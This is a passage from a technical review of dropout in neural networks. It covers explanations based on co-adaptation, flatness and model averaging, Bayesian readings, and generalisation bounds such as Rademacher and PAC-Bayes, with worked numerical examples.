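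The size of the units' contributions may explain why this disagrees with the wide-network result. In their curve-fitting experiments, Zhang and Xu started 1,000 units from random weights with a variance of about 0.25. For ReLU units and an input of 1, the squared contributions then add up to about 60 before training, although the target is well below 1. Many large contributions have to cancel to produce a small output, so the penalty is large. When each unit contributes about 1/N, the penalty is very small.

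Zhang and Xu also examined how the penalty affects the direction of each unit's incoming weights. Two units whose incoming weight vectors point the same way detect the same pattern. Suppose two units must together output 1 on one training example and 2 on another.

| Outputs of unit 1 | Outputs of unit 2 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 2 | 5 |
| 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 and 1 | 2.5 |

Both arrangements fit the data, but the penalty is half as large when the units do the same thing. If part of one unit's output differs in pattern from the target, the other unit has to cancel it, and both the mismatched part and the output that cancels it add to the penalty. The penalty formula, which favors copies, therefore also favors units that detect the same thing.

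Zhang and Xu prove a version of this for ReLU networks with one input that fit their training data perfectly. The output of such a network is a line made of straight pieces, with a kink wherever a unit switches on or off. If two units that switch on in the same direction have kinks at different places between two neighbouring training points, some tiny change in the weights lowers the penalty without affecting the fit. The same is true if the line alternates between bending upwards and downwards more often than fitting the data requires. The penalty therefore pushes the kinks together and removes unnecessary wiggles.

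Zhang and Xu trained 1,000 units with an S-shaped response to fit a curve that two such units can produce. Without dropout, the incoming weights stayed close to their random starting directions and the fitted curve oscillated between the training points. With a drop rate of 0.1, the weights gathered in a few directions, an effect the researchers call condensation, and the curve was much smoother. Noise from small batches did not produce condensation, but the penalty alone did, even when it was added only after ordinary training had already fitted the data. The wide network also generalised well with dropout once it had more than six training examples, the number of free parameters in the two-unit target, but it generalised badly without dropout.

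This is good evidence that dropout can make a network simpler, but it is hard to call the units more independent. Hundreds of them end up detecting the same few patterns, so they can do without particular partners only because the partners are interchangeable.

The result also seems to conflict with Mori and Mignacco's finding that dropout made the units' noise parts less alike. The two halves of the gradient may explain this. The penalty pushes units towards the same contributions, while the masking of updates makes them learn from different examples, so their errors become less alike. Which effect is stronger should depend on the width, the learning rate and the size of the contributions. A direct test would compare the similarity of units in networks trained with the penalty alone and with update masking alone. Neither Zhang and Xu nor Chizat and colleagues ran this test.

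### Flatter solutions

A solution is flat if small changes to the weights hardly raise the training risk. In experiments, flat solutions often generalise better than sharp ones. *Dropout in Training Neural Networks* (2021) reports that dropout finds flatter solutions than plain gradient descent, and that the noise from dropout is larger in directions where the loss rises more steeply. This noise should make it harder for training to settle in a sharp solution.

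Zhang and Xu found that four kinds of network reached flatter solutions and higher test accuracy with dropout. The gain in accuracy ranged from 0.6 percentage points on MNIST to 20.6 on CIFAR-100, where the network without dropout reached only 34.1 per cent. They attribute most of the flatness to the penalty, because training with the penalty alone gave flatter solutions than training with the noise term alone. They also prove that if a ReLU network with one hidden layer already fits its data perfectly, following the gradient of the risk plus the penalty makes the solution flatter, at least initially.

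Flatness is plausibly linked to the original idea of co-adaptation. If two units contribute 10 and −9, a 10 per cent change in the first unit's outgoing weight moves the output by 1. If they contribute 0.5 each, the same relative change moves it by 0.05. Solutions that need large contributions to precisely offset each other are sharp as well as co-adapted, so the penalty discourages both sharpness and co-adaptation.

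But flatness is a poor substitute for a measure of co-adaptation. In their theorem, Zhang and Xu measure flatness by the sum of the curvatures of the loss in all directions. This sum changes when we rescale a ReLU unit's weights in a way that leaves the network's function and the dependence between its units unchanged. For their plots, Zhang and Xu scaled the random changes to the size of the weights, which reduces this problem. Even then, the loss can be equally flat whether two units are identical or detect different things, so we can't tell from flatness which of these dropout produced.

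### Masks in deep networks

The effects of dropout masks accumulate across layers. *Dropout Universality* (Fernandez Sarmiento, 2026) analyzes two passes of the same input through a wide, untrained network. The two passes give identical activations in every layer if they use no dropout or share their masks. With independent masks, the activations differ. In a network without biases, the correlation between the two sets of weighted sums is 1−p after one masked layer, or 0.9 at a drop rate of p = 0.1. Later layers partly restore the correlation and new masks lower it again, until it settles below 1.

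A unit deep in the network receives a different version of the same input at every step, even if none of its immediate neighbours is missing. This kind of unreliability can't occur with a single hidden layer. It may also explain why dropout in the lower layers helped in Srivastava and colleagues' experiments. They suggested that this dropout gives the upper layers noisy inputs. To test where dropout is most useful, Fernandez Sarmiento applied a drop rate of 0.2 to three consecutive layers of a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. Masking the first three layers gave an average test loss of 1.82 and an accuracy of 43.1 per cent at the end of training, while masking the last three gave a loss of 3.62 and an accuracy of 39.5 per cent. The experiment supports masking the early layers, but it doesn't confirm that drifting activations are the reason, because the theory describes networks only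 before training and the correlations changed considerably once training began.

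## Model averaging as an alternative explanation

Hinton and colleagues gave a second explanation of dropout in the same paper. Training many different networks and averaging their predictions is a good way to lower test error, but it takes a lot of computation in both training and use. A network with N hidden units contains 2ᴺ subnetworks, one for each choice of units to drop. Hinton and colleagues describe dropout as a way to train all these subnetworks, which share weights, with little computation and to combine their predictions in a single pass through the full network. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still introduces dropout as an imitation of an ensemble average.

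Dropout trains its subnetworks only in a loose sense. The smallest network in the original MNIST experiments had two layers of 800 hidden units, which gives it 2^1600 subnetworks, a number with 482 digits. Training for 3,000 epochs on 60,000 images draws only 180 million masks. Almost all the subnetworks are therefore never trained themselves, and get their weights from updates made through other subnetworks.

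### The full network as a geometric mean

A classification network usually ends in a softmax, which computes a score z_c for each class c and turns the scores into probabilities:

q_c = exp(z_c) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(z_c) over all classes.

Suppose the network has one hidden layer and dropout acts only there. Under a mask m, the score for class c is z_c(m) = k_c + Σⱼ bⱼuⱼ_c aⱼ, where aⱼ is the output of hidden unit j, uⱼ_c is its weight to class c, k_c is a constant, and bⱼ = mⱼ/(1−p), which averages 1. A geometric mean is the exponential of the average of the logarithms. Hinton and colleagues state that the full network gives exactly the geometric mean of the subnetworks' predictions, which has a short proof.

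1. The logarithm of a subnetwork's probability for class c is z_c(m) − log Z(m).
2. Average this over the masks, weighting each by its probability. Because each bⱼ averages 1, the average of z_c(m) is z_c, the full network's score.
3. The average of log Z(m) is the same number for every class. Call it K.
4. The geometric mean for class c is therefore exp(z_c) · exp(−K). These values generally add up to less than 1, so we divide them by their sum. The factor exp(−K) cancels, which leaves the full network's softmax.

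The result is exact only after the division in the last step. All masks have equal weight at a drop rate of one half, while at other rates the more probable masks have more weight.

Suppose a network has two hidden units, two classes A and B, and a drop rate of one half. In the full network, unit 1 triples the odds of A over B and unit 2 doubles them, so the odds are 6 to 1. In a subnetwork, the surviving units send doubled outputs, which squares their factors to 9 for unit 1 and 4 for unit 2.

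| Hidden units present | Odds for A | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 36 | 0.973 | 0.027 |
| 1 only | 9 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 2 only | 4 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| none | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| **Geometric mean** | **6** | **0.769** | **0.128** |
| **After dividing by the sum** | **6** | **0.857** | **0.143** |

The last row matches the full network, whose probability for A is 6/7. The arithmetic mean of the four probabilities is lower, at 0.793.

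The proof holds for any weights, so a network trained without dropout is also the geometric mean of its 2ᴺ subnetworks, even if it overfits badly. The identity therefore can't explain the benefit of dropout by itself. If averaging is the explanation, dropout must help by making the subnetworks better, since it trains them to predict on their own.

### What the average is guaranteed to beat

A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean of the same numbers. The arithmetic means of the class probabilities add up to 1, so the geometric means add up to at most 1, and they reach 1 only if all the subnetworks give the same probabilities. In the example they add up to 0.898. Dividing by 0.898 raises the log probability of both classes by 0.108. If A is correct, the subnetworks' average log probability is −0.262 and the full network's is −0.154. If B is correct, they are −2.054 and −1.946.

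For squared error, the guarantee follows from the formula used earlier to derive the dropout penalty, in which the subnetworks' average squared error equals the full network's squared error plus the variance of the subnetworks' outputs.

In both cases the gain from model averaging, taken over the training data, equals the dropout penalty. The guarantee is therefore equivalent to the penalty never being negative in these models.

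This guarantee is weak because the average can do worse than individual subnetworks. When A is correct, for example, it does worse than the subnetwork with both units. The guarantee also applies only to comparisons between the full network and its own subnetworks, not with a network trained without dropout. Before any training with dropout, the three-unit network in the first section made no error, while its subnetworks had an average squared error of 9. A large gap between a network and its subnetworks is therefore not a sign that the network will do well on new data.

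Dropout training also works against the gain from averaging. Srivastava and colleagues note that combining models helps most when the models differ from one another, but training with dropout reduces the penalty, which measures how much the subnetworks differ.

In deeper networks the guarantee still holds for the true average, but the full network may approximate that average poorly. In Helmbold and Long's example with a negative penalty, the average of the subnetworks' outputs has a squared error of 49, lower than the subnetworks' average squared error of 54, but the full network's squared error is 64.

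### How close the full network comes to the true average

That example is extreme, and the averaging seems to be much more accurate in trained networks. *Maxout Networks* (2013) points out that it remains exact through any number of linear layers. It should therefore be nearly exact in a deep network if the masks seldom move a unit from one linear piece of its response to another.

Srivastava and colleagues checked the approximation on MNIST against Monte Carlo averaging, in which they drew k random subnetworks for each test image and averaged their predictions. It took about 50 subnetworks to match the full network. Using more gave slightly better results, but the difference was well within one standard deviation. The full network therefore gives about the same accuracy with about a fiftieth of the computation.

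Averaging over randomly sampled subnetworks adds noise. In *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013) avoided this noise by using networks small enough to run every subnetwork. Each network had two hidden layers of ten ReLU units, which gives 2²⁰ masks, or just over a million. They used seven two-class tasks: four pairs of MNIST digits, two pairs of forest types, and an artificial task with 100 training points. For each task, they trained 50 networks with different settings and compared the test error of the exact geometric mean of the subnetworks' predictions with that of the full network. They found no significant difference on any task.

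The same networks gave similar results with the arithmetic mean, which ensembles more commonly use. Test error with the two means never differed by more than 0.75 percentage points. These networks are tiny, but the Monte Carlo result on MNIST suggests the same for large ones.

The type of unit also affects how closely halving the weights approximates the geometric mean. *Maxout Networks* compared predictions made with halved weights to the geometric mean of predictions from sampled subnetworks. The match was closer for maxout units, which return the largest of several linear functions, than for tanh units, which are curved almost everywhere.

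The full network approximates the average of its subnetworks well, at least in the networks that researchers have checked. This supports the test-time half of the averaging account, but it doesn't show whether averaging is the reason for the lower test error.

### An ensemble without shared weights

If averaging is what matters, separately trained subnetworks should also do well. Warde-Farley and colleagues tested this on all ten MNIST digits.

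1. They tried 50 settings for a network with two ReLU layers and dropout. The best one had a test error of 1.06 per cent.
2. With the same settings they trained 360 separate networks. Each had one random mask, which stayed fixed during training and testing.
3. Each network trained on its own random resample of the training images, drawn with replacement, as in the standard ensemble method called bagging.
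4. They combined the 360 networks' predictions by their geometric mean.

The ensemble made 166 test errors (1.66 per cent), while the single network trained with dropout made 106. The ensemble did no better than the best ordinary network in the original comparison, which made 160 errors, though the architectures differ.

The comparison is not quite fair to the ensemble. The settings came from a search that favoured dropout, and 360 networks are very few compared with the number of subnetworks in a dropout network. Resampling also gives each network less varied data, since a resample as large as the original set contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct images. Still, the gap is large, and it suggests that weight sharing accounts for much of dropout's benefit. Hinton and colleagues had expected this. They called dropout an extreme form of bagging, in which sharing regularises each model's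 weights far better than shrinking them towards zero would.

Weight sharing also makes the averaging account similar to the co-adaptation account. When many subnetworks share a unit's weights, that unit has to be useful with many sets of other units.

### The same noise with a shared error

Warde-Farley and colleagues then asked whether dropout works simply because networks learn to tolerate noise. They designed a method called dropout boosting, which draws the same masks as dropout and updates only the units that are present. Dropout trains these units on the error of the current subnetwork, whereas dropout boosting trains them on the error of the whole ensemble, which the researchers approximated with the full network.

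They trained 50 networks with dropout boosting and 50 with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, using the same 50 settings as for dropout. Dropout consistently outperformed ordinary training, but dropout boosting was on average hardly better, and the difference was not statistically significant (p > 0.7). They concluded that noise identical to dropout's is not enough to explain dropout's advantage, and that the subnetworks have to learn to predict separately.

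The result fits the averaging account, because bagging needs members that predict well on their own, but it fits the co-adaptation account equally well. In the earlier example, two units contribute 10 and −9 and the correct answer is 1, so the ensemble makes no error. Dropout boosting therefore leaves both units unchanged, while dropout changes them.

Later work by Chizat and colleagues conflicts with this result. In a network with one hidden layer, the geometric-mean identity makes the ensemble's loss equal to the ordinary training loss, so dropout boosting becomes update masking, which nearly matched dropout in their experiment. Warde-Farley and colleagues used a second hidden layer, so dropout boosting still passed noisy signals from one layer to the next. They also used all ten digits instead of two. Either difference might explain the disagreement, but neither group tested this.

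### The Bayesian reading

Bayesian statistics offers a more principled kind of model averaging. It weights each possible setting of a network's parameters by its posterior probability, which depends on a prior assumption and on how well the setting fits the data. Srivastava and colleagues regarded dropout as a substitute that needs less computation and gives every subnetwork equal weight.

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that training with dropout and weight decay approximately minimises the distance between a simple distribution over weights and the posterior of a probabilistic model called a deep Gaussian process. In the simple distribution, random columns of each weight matrix are zero. The paper also proposed MC dropout, which keeps drawing masks after training and averages the outputs of many passes to make a prediction, as in Monte Carlo averaging.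 The spread of the outputs measures the model's uncertainty.

The main criticism is that this spread doesn't shrink with more data. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves that with a fixed drop rate, repeating every training example any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. Consider a model with one weight, an input that is always 1 and a correct answer that is always 1. If the drop rate is one half and the weight is doubled whenever it is kept, dropout training without weight decay settles on a weight of 0.5, so half of the passes output 0 and half output 1. This is true after ten examples and after ten thousand, whereas a Bayesian posterior would narrow around 1.

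Tuning the drop rate on the training data reduces the problem. Without this tuning, the ensemble interpretation is more plausible than the Bayesian one, according to *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) also showed in *Variational Bayesian dropout* that the distance minimised in the Bayesian derivation is undefined for dropout's distribution, and replaced it with a modified measure that gives the same gradients.

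### Where averaging and co-adaptation predict different results

The two accounts disagree most clearly about the ensemble of 360 networks. If dropout's benefit comes from averaging many different models, separate weights should not hurt the ensemble, since they let its models differ more. If the benefit comes from preventing co-adaptation, the ensemble should do worse than dropout, because each unit trains with the same partners throughout and can learn to depend on them. The result favours the co-adaptation account but is not decisive, because the tuning was unequal. Warde-Farley and colleagues took the same view, but left open the relative importance of the huge ensemble and the units' "mixability".

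Averaging separate networks reduces error even when each is trained with dropout. Srivastava and colleagues list results from the 2012 ImageNet competition in which one convolutional network with dropout had a top-five validation error of 18.2 per cent, and averaging the predictions of five such networks lowered it to 16.4 per cent. If a network with dropout already captured most of the benefit of averaging a vast number of models, adding four more networks should have helped little.

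*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) measures an ensemble method by the number of independently trained networks needed to match its performance. Most of the popular methods tested, a group that included dropout, average dozens of predictions but do no better than an ensemble of a few independently trained networks. On three image-classification architectures, networks without dropout mostly matched those with it once both had well-calibrated probabilities. The number of subnetworks, 2ᴺ, is therefore a poor measure of how much the averaging helps.

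Averaging matters even less in large networks. Maass and Chizat (2026), in *Dropout and Random Gradient Masking Are Asymptotically Equivalent in Large ResNets*, extend the theory of update masking to residual networks, in which each layer adds a small correction to the previous layer's output. They prove that as these networks become deeper, or deeper and wider, training with dropout at a fixed rate and training with update masking follow the same path. The proof assumes smoother layers than practical networks have and a fixed number of training steps. In this limit, every subnetwork that dropout draws makes almost the same prediction as the full network, so averaging them gains nothing. Maass and Chizat add that preventing co-adaptation is also an unlikely explanation of update masking, since each update depends on all the units. If dropout still helps in very large networks of this kind,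 neither explanation from 2012 accounts for it.

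## Generalisation bounds for dropout

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how far the test risk can exceed the training risk, with high probability over the choice of training examples. Proving that less co-adapted units generalise better would require such a theorem. Theorists have proved several bounds for dropout since 2013, most using Rademacher complexity.

### Rademacher complexity

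The Rademacher complexity of a class of functions measures how well its members can match random signs. Take n inputs and toss a fair coin for each one to get a sign σᵢ of +1 or −1. Find the function in the class whose outputs agree best with the signs, and average its score over all possible tosses:

complexity = average over the signs of [ largest value of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) for any f in the class ].

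Two inputs have four possible sign patterns. The table gives the best score for each of three classes of functions whose outputs are +1 or −1.

| Signs | Only "always +1" | "Always +1" and "always −1" | All four possible functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| + − | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| − + | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| − − | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average (complexity)** | **0** | **0.5** | **1** |

A single function cannot adapt to the signs, so its complexity is 0. The class of all functions can fit any labels, so a perfect fit by one of its members is not evidence of learning. With 100 inputs, the complexity of the two constant functions falls to 0.08, while that of the class of all functions stays at 1.

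The link to the generalisation gap takes three steps.

1. Imagine a second sample of n examples from the same source. The average loss on it equals the test risk, so the expected gap is at most the expected value of the largest difference in loss between the two samples that any function in the class can produce.
2. Swapping the i-th examples of the two samples leaves their source unchanged but reverses the sign of the i-th difference. The differences therefore behave like losses multiplied by random signs.
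3. The largest sum of losses with random signs is what the complexity measures. It counts twice because there are two samples.

For losses between 0 and 1, the result is that with probability at least 1−η, every function in the class satisfies

test risk ≤ training risk + 2 · complexity + 3 · √(ln(2/η)/(2n)),

where the complexity is that of the losses. The last term is about 0.04 for 10,000 examples and η = 0.05. Because the inequality holds for every function at once, it also holds for the one that training happens to choose.

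The bound is useful only if the complexity is well below 1. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) predicts a complexity close to 1 for deep binary classifiers, which would make the bound trivial. A useful bound for dropout therefore has to show that dropout confines training to a smaller class of networks.

### Bounds that assume small weights

Three groups made the hypothesis class smaller by assuming in advance that the weights are small. Wan and colleagues (2013) took this approach for DropConnect, a variant that drops single weights instead of units. Zhai and Wang (2018) used a generalisation bound based on this assumption to adjust the drop rates during training. Gao and Zhou (2014), in *Dropout Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, covered networks of any depth.

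Gao and Zhou assume that no input is longer than B and that no first-layer unit has an incoming weight vector longer than B₀. In each later layer j, the absolute incoming weights of a unit add up to at most Bⱼ. If dropout acts on the inputs and on all k hidden layers of a ReLU network, then

complexity ≤ (1−p)^((k+1)/2) · B · B₀B₁⋯Bₖ / √n.

At a drop rate of one half, the first factor is 1/4 with three hidden layers and 1/32 with nine, which they describe as an exponential reduction.

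Much of this reduction comes from the scale of the signals. Gao and Zhou do not rescale the units that remain, so each layer with dropout passes on a weaker signal, which matches random signs less well. If we multiply the surviving outputs by 1/(1−p) in all k+1 places and keep the same limits on the weights, the factor becomes (1−p)^(−(k+1)/2). With three hidden layers and p = 1/2, that is 4 instead of 1/4. Without rescaling, a network would need larger weights to fit the same answers, and the bound would grow with them. Both risks in the theorem are also for a network with units missing, so the theorem does not cover the full network used after training.

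The proof removes any relation between units early on. If the absolute weights in a sum add up to at most Bⱼ, the sum can match random signs at most Bⱼ times as well as its best single unit. Gao and Zhou therefore replace each layer with one unit and work down to the inputs. They mention co-adaptation only as the likely reason dropout lowers the training risk, and they leave that to future work, though experiments have mostly found that dropout raises the training risk.

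### McAllester's bound for randomised predictors

David McAllester's *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with a Dropout Bound* (2013) instead uses PAC-Bayes theory, which concerns predictors that draw their weights at random. The bound grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of weights after training is from a prior distribution fixed before training.

McAllester's predictor drops each weight with probability p and adds Gaussian noise to the rest, and the prior does the same around weights of zero. The divergence is then (1−p)/2 · ‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, because each weight costs half its square and counts only when it survives. *Statistical Agnostic Regression* (2024) restates the bound for linear models. For losses up to L and a fixed constant c > 1/2, it is equivalent to

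test risk ≤ 1/(1 − 1/(2c)) · [ training risk + (cL/n) · ( (1−p)/2 · ‖w‖² + ln(1/η) ) ].

With c = 1, L = 1, 10,000 examples, squared weights that add up to 1,000 and η = 0.05, the part of the bound that does not depend on the training risk is 0.10 without dropout and 0.05 at a drop rate of one half. This reduction assumes, as Gao and Zhou's theorem does, that the weights do not grow to make up for the missing ones. Rescaling the surviving weights turns the factor 1−p into 1/(1−p). The penalty is a sum over single weights, so it is the same whether or not the weights depend on each other.

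### A better rate for sorting documents

Wager, Fithian and colleagues proved a stronger result in *Altitude Training* (2014) for linear classifiers that sort documents into two classes. In their model, each document has a topic, which determines how often each word occurs on average, and the word counts are independent once the topic is fixed. Dropout deletes each occurrence of a word with probability p. At a drop rate of one half, the classifier trains on documents missing about half their words and is then used on whole ones. The title compares this to athletes training at altitude and competing at sea level.

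The classifier's score is the sum of the weights of a document's words. In a long document the score is roughly normally distributed, and the error rate depends on the ratio of its mean to its standard deviation. Deleting half of the words halves the mean but divides the standard deviation only by √2, so the ratio falls by a factor of √2. If the ratio is 2.5 for whole documents, the error rate is 0.6 per cent for whole documents and 3.9 per cent for half-documents. The tail of the normal distribution shrinks so fast that doubling the squared ratio roughly squares the error rate. A classifier that does fairly well on half-documents should therefore do very well on whole ones.

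The theorem concerns excess error, the amount by which a trained classifier's error rate exceeds that of the best linear one. Up to constants and logarithms,

excess error with dropout ≤ (excess error without dropout)^(1/(1−p)) + 1/√(document length),

where dropout's excess is measured against the best linear classifier for documents with words missing. For a vocabulary of d words and n documents, the usual bound without dropout is √(d/n), which becomes d/n at a drop rate of one half. With 10,000 words and a million documents, it falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The other term is still 0.05 for documents of 400 words, so the improvement matters mainly for long documents.

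Dropout could also do harm if the best classifier for shortened documents were a poor one for whole documents. Wager and colleagues prove that the ideal decision rule is the same for both if a document's length does not depend on its topic. They also place dropout between unregularised logistic regression, at a drop rate of 0, and naive Bayes, as the drop rate approaches 1. Intermediate drop rates balance the advantage of naive Bayes on scarce data against its errors when words are not independent.

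The theorem assumes that the number of distinct topics is limited and that the weights are spread over many words, with none much larger than the rest. The second assumption resembles the effect dropout's inventors hoped for, since no small group of features can dominate. The theorem does not show that dropout produces such weights.

### Test risk against the dropout objective

Mou and colleagues (2018) removed the limits on the weights and assumed only that the network's output stays within a fixed range. Their bound compares the test risk with the dropout objective instead of the training risk. As Arora and colleagues point out, the dropout objective already includes the penalty, which does not shrink as the number of examples grows. The bound therefore guarantees that the generalisation gap falls as 1/√n only if the drop rate falls at that speed too, but people usually keep the drop rate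 fixed, often at one half.

How much this matters depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose a layer of 1,000 ReLU units fits targets of +1 and −1, and half of the units are active on each example and contribute equally to the output. At a drop rate of one half, the penalty is then 0.002, which is negligible. Uneven or opposing contributions would raise it.

### Convergence with nearly fixed features

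Mianjy and Arora (2020), in *On Convergence and Generalization of Dropout Training*, analyse dropout training in a ReLU network with one wide hidden layer. When the layer is wide enough, each unit's incoming weights barely move from their random starting values, and training resembles fitting a linear classifier to fixed features. These features define a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Mianjy and Arora assume that the kernel of an infinitely wide network separates the two classes with a positive margin. Under this assumption, they prove that dropout training with the logistic loss brings the test error within ε of its optimum in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε.

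The theorem shows that dropout does not prevent successful training in this setting, but it does not show that dropout helps, since similar guarantees exist for ordinary gradient descent under the same kind of assumption. It is also little evidence for or against the co-adaptation explanation, which concerns the features that units learn, because those features hardly change here.

| Result | Applies to | Main assumption | What it limits |
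|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues; Gao and Zhou; Zhai and Wang | Neural networks | Weights of limited size | Complexity of the class |
| McAllester | Randomised predictors | Prior fixed before training | Test risk |
| Wager and colleagues | Linear document classifiers | Topic model, spread-out weights | Excess error |
| Mou and colleagues | Neural networks | Outputs of limited size | Test risk minus dropout objective |
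| Mianjy and Arora (2020) | One wide hidden layer | Fixed kernel separates the classes | Test error after a number of steps |

None of these assumptions or conclusions refers to one unit's dependence on another.

### Small penalties and large weights

Arora and colleagues wanted a bound that depends only on the dropout penalty, without extra limits on the weights. But a small penalty does not guarantee small weights. In their example, the inputs are two-dimensional vectors of length 1. With a small probability q, the input is (1, 0). Otherwise its first coordinate is −q/(1−q), which makes the average input zero. A ReLU unit with the weight vector (1/√q, 0) outputs 1/√q on the rare input and 0 on the others, so its mean squared activation is q · (1/q) = 1 however small q is. If q is 1 in 10,000, the weight vector has a length of 100.

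A network trained only with dropout may have weights far beyond the limits that Gao and Zhou, Wan and colleagues, and Zhai and Wang assume. Their theorems apply if something else, such as max-norm regularisation, keeps the weights within those limits.

### The bound for film ratings

The first bound that Arora and colleagues derive from the penalty is for matrix completion, the film-rating model of the earlier sections. They take the product of the two factor matrices that minimises the dropout objective and clip its predictions to the range from −1 to 1. Let α be the squared nuclear norm of this product, weighted by how often each row and column appears. If the larger side of the matrix has d rows, then with probability at least 1−η,

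test risk ≤ training risk + 8 · √( (2α · d ln d + ¼ ln(2/η)) / n ).

The theorem assumes that the true ratings follow a matrix with no entry larger than 1 in absolute value (its stated condition is stricter) and that no combination of user and film is too rare. For a table the size of MovieLens, the rarest combination must be at least about a thirtieth as likely as the average one. Real ratings probably don't meet this requirement, because some films get very few ratings.

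With 72,000 users and 10 million ratings, the last term is about 3.2 · √α. Predictions with a root-mean-square size of 1 have an α of at least 1, so the term is at least 3.2, while predicting 0 for every film gives a loss of at most 1. Even 3.2 is optimistic, because the derivation leaves out an unspecified constant from an earlier theorem. Arora and colleagues also prove a version that falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n, but it contains the cube of ln n and comes to about 670α times another unspecified constant for MovieLens.

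The bound ties the generalisation gap to a quantity that dropout reduces, but it applies to a class of matrices rather than networks. Two models whose weight matrices have the same product make the same predictions and belong to the same class, whether their hidden units contribute evenly or cancel one another.

### Networks with limited total flow

For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output, Arora and colleagues use the flow of each unit, the measure of its typical contribution that also underlies their index. Here they average the activation over the data distribution instead of the training sample. Their class contains all networks whose flows add up to at most α. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total flow is at most √(N · penalty/λ), where N is the number of hidden units and λ = p/(1−p), so at a fixed width a small penalty means a small total flow.

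The theorem also needs a condition on the inputs. For every weight vector v, the ReLU must preserve at least a share β of the mean square of the weighted sum:

average of max(0, v·x)² ≥ β · average of (v·x)².

β takes its most favourable value, ½, when x and −x are equally likely. In the example with the rare point (1, 0), β is at most q, because a unit with the opposite weights loses nearly all its signal. If q is 1 in 10,000, the bound is about 70 times weaker than at β = ½.

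Under this condition, Arora and colleagues prove that

complexity ≤ 2α · √(r/(βn)),

where r is the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary. The proof has five steps.

1. Divide each unit's activation by its root-mean-square value. The network's output becomes a sum of these normalised units, and the absolute size of each coefficient is the unit's flow.
2. Since the flows add up to at most α, the network can match random signs no better than α times the best single normalised unit.
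3. By the condition on the inputs, the weighted sum inside a normalised unit has a mean square of at most 1/β.
4. The ReLU never increases differences between its inputs, so removing it does not lower the complexity. This leaves linear functions.
5. Linear functions with a mean square of at most 1/β have a complexity of at most √(r/(βn)). The factor 2 comes from allowing either sign for a unit's coefficient.

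Step 2 works the same way as Gao and Zhou's proof and leaves only one unit, so the bound cannot reflect the dependence between units. Contributions of 10 and −9 have a total flow of 19 whether they cancel on every example or are never active at the same time. The theorem penalises large contributions, which strong cancellation requires, but not that dependence.

Even the definition of co-adaptation that Arora and colleagues use, uneven flow, does not enter the bound in the expected way. The earlier formula that links the penalty to their index φ, which is 1 when all flows are equal, can be rearranged as

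total flow = φ · √(N · penalty/λ).

For a given penalty, uneven flows therefore have a lower total and give a lower bound. For example, if the squared flows of four units add up to 1, four equal flows of 0.5 have a total of 2, whereas a single unit carrying all the flow gives a total of 1 and a bound half as large. Dropout does push flows towards equality, but the bound depends on the total flow, not on how evenly the units share it.

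### How tight the bound is

Arora and colleagues also prove that, on typical data, the class of networks with penalty/λ at most s has complexity at least a constant times √(N · s · r/n). Their upper bound for the same class is larger only by a constant factor and a factor of 1/√β.

The lower bound uses the identity max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, which lets a pair of ReLU units compute any linear function. A layer of N units can hold N/2 copies of the pair, each with a small outgoing weight. Because copying lowers the penalty, a wide layer can compute large linear functions at a small penalty. Any bound on this class that uses the penalty alone must therefore include the factor N. This result concerns the whole class, and the trained network may generalise much better than the worst network in it.

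### Putting numbers into the bound

For squared loss and outputs clipped to the range from −1 to 1, the theorem implies that

test risk ≤ training risk + 16α · √(r/(βn)) + 12 · √(ln(2/η)/(2n)).

Arora and colleagues' MNIST task, telling 4 from 7 with labels of +1 and −1, has about 12,000 training images of 784 pixels. With the most favourable β, the middle term is 16α · √(784 / (0.5 × 12,000)), or about 5.8α. The last term adds 0.15 at η = 0.05. If always-black pixels reduce the number of independent directions to 600, the middle term is still about 5.1α.

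A network's root-mean-square output is at most its total flow, so fitting labels of +1 and −1 requires an α of about 1 or more. The bound is then at least 5.8, but clipping already keeps every squared error at or below 4, and a network that always outputs 0 has a risk of 1.

A smaller flow doesn't make the bound useful. A network with a flow α below 1 has a training risk of at least about (1−α)², so the bound on its true risk is at least about (1−α)² + 5.8α. For every positive α, this is above 1, the risk of always outputting 0. The bound could fall below 1 only with more than about 100,000 images, and guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 at a flow of 1 would take about 40 million.

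Their bound on classification error has a middle term half as large, 2.9α, but an error rate cannot exceed 1, and random guessing achieves 0.5.

Even these figures are too favourable for the original images. Pixel values are never negative, so a unit with a weight of −1 on every pixel always outputs zero, and no positive β satisfies the condition. Arora and colleagues avoid this problem by multiplying each training image by a random sign while keeping its label, which makes x and −x equally likely. The bound for the original images then becomes twice the training risk on the altered images, plus about 11.8α and a larger final term. They report that the sign changes did not affect the networks' performance.

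The bound is more useful for ranking networks by their generalisation gap. Across drop rates, networks with a smaller α/√n also had a smaller gap on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Arora and colleagues then trained deeper convolutional networks on all ten classes of these data sets and of CIFAR-10, with dropout in the top hidden layer. They found that √(N · penalty/n), where N is the width of that layer, followed the gap well. These results are evidence that total flow is related to overfitting, but weaker evidence that it causes overfitting, because a higher drop rate changes much else besides the flow.

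Other bounds based on the size of the weights have similar problems. According to *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), they are not useful for networks with far more weights than examples, and can be higher for networks that generalise better.

### Bounds from 2024 and 2025

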